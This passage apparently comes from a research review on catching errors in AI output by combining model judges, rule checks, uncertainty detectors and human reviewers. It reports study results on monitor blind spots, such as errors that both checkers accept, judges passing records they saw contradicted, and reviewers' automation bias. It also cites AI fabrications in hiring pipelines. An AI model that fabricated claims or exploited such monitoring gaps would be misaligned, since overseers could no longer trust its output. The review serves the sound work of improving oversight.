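The largest gain comes from a test that paired model judges with fixed rules. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took correct records of AI agents working in a simulated health record system and inserted one error into each of 416 copies. Six open models judged the records, and a rule-based program checked them for problems such as a missing laboratory test. The table shows the share of errors caught overall and for six of the eight error types.

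| Inserted error | Rules | Majority of judges |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 100% | 95% |
| Order reported but never placed | 100% | 90% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 70% | 35% |
| All eight types | 71% | 87% |

Flagging every record that failed either the rules or a majority vote of the judges caught 97% of the errors, close to the roughly 96% expected if the two methods' misses were independent. Combining only the six judges added little. Together, they flagged faulty records at a rate 85 percentage points higher than correct ones, compared with 81 points for the best judge alone.

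About a dozen of the 60 inserted errors got past both checks, and all of them were reported values that contradicted the record. In 9 of the 40 explanations that Ghafouri reviewed, a judge noticed the contradiction and still passed the record.

The study does not show how many false alarms the rules would add in live use. Ghafouri started only with records that had already passed the same rules, so the rules could not raise a false alarm on them. The inserted errors were also of known types, several of which the rules directly address.

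Combining detectors that read the same evidence in different ways may not improve detection. *PARALLAX* (2026) combined four detectors that all read a model's hidden states. On two datasets of text that models wrote during the test, the combination scored 0.03 and 0.06 lower than the best single detector.

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) compared three families of detector, based on repeated answers, token probabilities and model judges. Across three models and four question sets, detectors from two different families disagreed on 4% to 57% of hallucinations. Each disagreement is an error that one detector caught and the other missed, so a low figure means a second detector can add very little. A high figure is less informative because two weak detectors often disagree by chance, and the 57% came from a pair with AUCs of only 0.67 and 0.63. On questions with no answer, all three families performed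 close to chance, and Chauhan recommends declining such questions before any detector scores them.

### Flag if either does, only if both do, or ask a person?

*Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares the two simplest rules for combining detectors, using two uncertainty signals on a model that answers questions about images. The better signal alone missed 9.4% of hallucinations. Flagging an answer if either signal was high lowered this to 7.6%, so the second signal caught only about a fifth of what the better one had missed. If the two signals' misses had been independent, this rule would have missed only 1.1%. Requiring both signals to be high raised the miss rate to 13.4%.

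In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), a second classifier raised detections from 46 of 49 to 48, and a third added none. Flagging whenever any detector raises an alert also adds false alarms. The combined false alarm rate is at least the highest individual rate and at most the sum of the individual rates. An operator who wants to keep the false alarm rate fixed has to make each detector stricter about what it flags, which loses some of the added detections.

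A system can also send a person only the claims on which two checkers disagree, but then nobody reviews the errors that both checkers accept. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, the checkers disagreed on only 39% to 43% of the more accurate checker's errors.

The number of errors caught also depends on the human reviewer. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos after errors were planted in some of the assessments. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. The table applies these rates to the earlier example, in which two detectors with correlated misses and false alarms check 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrong.

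| Rule | Errors missed | Correct claims withheld | Claims a person reads |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One detector | 30.0 | 90.0 | 0 |
| Withhold if either flags | 19.5 | 130.5 | 0 |
| Withhold only if both flag | 40.5 | 49.5 | 0 |
| Withhold if both flag, perfect reviewer decides disputes | 19.5 | 49.5 | 102 |
| Withhold if both flag, *EduPanel* reviewer decides disputes | 31.3 | 57.6 | 102 |
| *EduPanel* reviewer decides every claim that either flags | 64.6 | 13.1 | 211 |

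A perfect reviewer of disputed claims would miss no more errors than the "either" rule and would release 81 correct claims that the rule withholds. If the reviewer performs at the *EduPanel* rates instead, the system misses about as many errors as one detector alone but withholds fewer correct claims. If that reviewer decides every flagged claim, not just the disputed ones, the system releases almost two thirds of the errors, because the reviewer clears many claims that the detectors rightly flagged. The *EduPanel* rates come from judging videos, which differs from checking facts, so an operator should measure its own reviewers before letting them overrule a detector.

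### What happened when 416 people had AI assistance

People are a promising second check because their mistakes differ from a model's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and models, compared with 0.60 between those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. People were less accurate overall than either model, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of eight datasets.

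Sampura Research led the study, with co-authors at several universities, including Stanford, and at the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online participants on 3,957 questions. Participants decided, for example, whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out a plan, or which statements about a culture were true. Other tasks involved factual questions and reasoning puzzles. Three people answered each question in each of three conditions, and their most common answer counted:

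- **No assistance.** People answered alone.
- **Candidate answers.** Sonnet offered up to three answers in random order, each with a short reason.
- **Subtasks.** Gemini divided the question into parts and filled in those it was confident about. The person could edit these and answered the rest.

| Condition | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Change where the model was right |
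|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No assistance | 62.5% | 36.7% (Sonnet), 36.2% (Gemini) | – |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed because people did better on questions the model got right and worse on those it got wrong. The losses matter more when people serve as a second check. Without assistance, people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions. When people saw Sonnet's candidate answers, that share fell to about 7%.

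When the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another candidate was correct, people choosing from the list picked the correct one only 11% of the time on questions about deception and 16% of the time on questions about which reply a user preferred. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet had ranked first, so they can't have been deferring to its ranking. The wrong answer, or the reason given for it, may have been more convincing.

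The study does not prove that assistance caused the drop. The researchers collected data for each condition separately, and their records do not show that participants were randomly assigned. The "model errors" come from separate runs of Sonnet and Gemini, so participants may not have seen the same wrong answers. The assistants also had no web search, while the models used for comparison had it on two of the datasets. Web search is unlikely to matter for robot plans, but people with assistance recognised fewer of the unsafe plans too (81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks, down from 89.7% without assistance). Each kind of assistance used only one model, and the participants were not professional reviewers.

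Knowing when to trust the person over the model is a separate problem. Choosing perfectly between Sonnet's answer and the unassisted human answer would have given the right answer 78.0% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence score and human-model pairing. Even when they picked the best selection rule for each combination in hindsight, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than always using the more accurate of the two sources.

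### What one reviewer caught in a hiring pipeline

*Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (Takano, 2026) tested review on a task closer to hallucination detection. The study paired each of ten invented résumés with two of 20 job descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each résumé three times for each of its two jobs, which gave 60 runs per condition. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from another company, then counted the claims that the original résumé did not support.

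With an ordinary prompt, outputs contained an average of 6.80 fabrications. Adding strict rules to the prompt, such as a ban on unsupported additions, lowered the average to 0.92, a drop of 86%, but half of the outputs still contained at least one fabrication.

In another 60 runs with the ordinary prompt, a person corrected each résumé before the next stage used it. This reduced the number of résumés containing fabrications from 58 to 45, and the average number of fabrications per résumé from 6.88 to 2.82.

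| Kind of fabrication | Before review | After review | Removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Invented identity details | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Skills or credentials listed as absent | 47 | 14 | 70% |
| Altered claims | 94 | 34 | 64% |
| Dropped qualifiers, such as "basic" | 22 | 10 | 55% |
| Other new claims | 244 | 111 | 55% |

The reviewer caught every invented name but missed almost half of the plausible additions. Takano was the only reviewer, so these catch rates may not apply to anyone else. Takano considers them a plausible lower bound because the review was done without software for comparing the texts. But Takano did have a list of every true claim in each résumé and of tempting false claims, which few reviewers have in practice. The automatic count is also imperfect, since it agreed with a blind manual check about whether any fabrication was present on only 17 of 20 outputs.

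Takano did not test prompt rules and review together. If review removed the same share of fabrications from outputs written under the rules, about 0.4 per résumé would remain. This estimate assumes that reviewers stay just as alert when there are far fewer fabrications to find.

### Automation bias and rare errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation over one's own correct judgement. A related problem is *complacency*, where people monitor a system less closely when they trust it and are busy. Shi and colleagues cite research on both that predates current language models, including studies of pilots. Their own results fit automation bias, since people who saw a model's suggestions were wrong more often where the model was wrong.

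Reviewers have little reason to stay alert when errors are rare. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of records were faulty, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct. A reviewer would dismiss three false warnings for every correct one and might come to expect the next one to be false too. Rereading the records that the judge passed would turn up even fewer errors, only about one in 640 records at the same rates.

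These are calculated odds, and Ghafouri did not test how people respond to them. Reviewers' attention plausibly declines under such conditions, but the size of the effect for language model output is unknown.

Professionals do not always check carefully either. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an appeal in which neither the lawyer who cited invented court cases nor the trial court had caught them. The trial court relied on the cases in its order, which the appeal court vacated.

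### What helps reviewers?

Shi and colleagues report that in an earlier fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, people relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not the model's conclusion. Another approach is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's. Research on such "cognitive forcing" found that it can reduce overreliance, but Shi and colleagues have not yet tested it on their tasks.

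Telling reviewers specifically where to look may also help. Each job description in Takano's experiment contained a requirement that the candidate did not meet. The share of résumés implying that the candidate met it fell from 47% before review to 2% after. The reviewer's last step was to compare the résumé with the job's requirements, which probably explains much of this drop. Takano proposes software that highlights differences from the source and lost qualifiers, because a reviewer easily overlooks these. The idea is sensible and easy to try, but the experiment did not test it.

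Directing reviewers to disputed claims saves work but exposes fewer than half of the better checker's errors. An operator can find some of the rest, without knowing the right answers, by asking both models about opposite statements. If both accept "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and also "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", both have made an error. Gorbett and colleagues found that this exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their written verdicts, depending on the dataset and after correcting for a tendency to say yes. The method cannot expose an error when both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

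Reviewers can also start with the claims that look most suspicious among those both models accepted. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier on the models' internal activity to rank these claims. Among the top 10%, between 31% and 48% were false, compared with 5% to 18% in a random sample. The ranking had an AUC of 0.82 on familiar datasets but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones, so an operator would need labelled examples from its own traffic.
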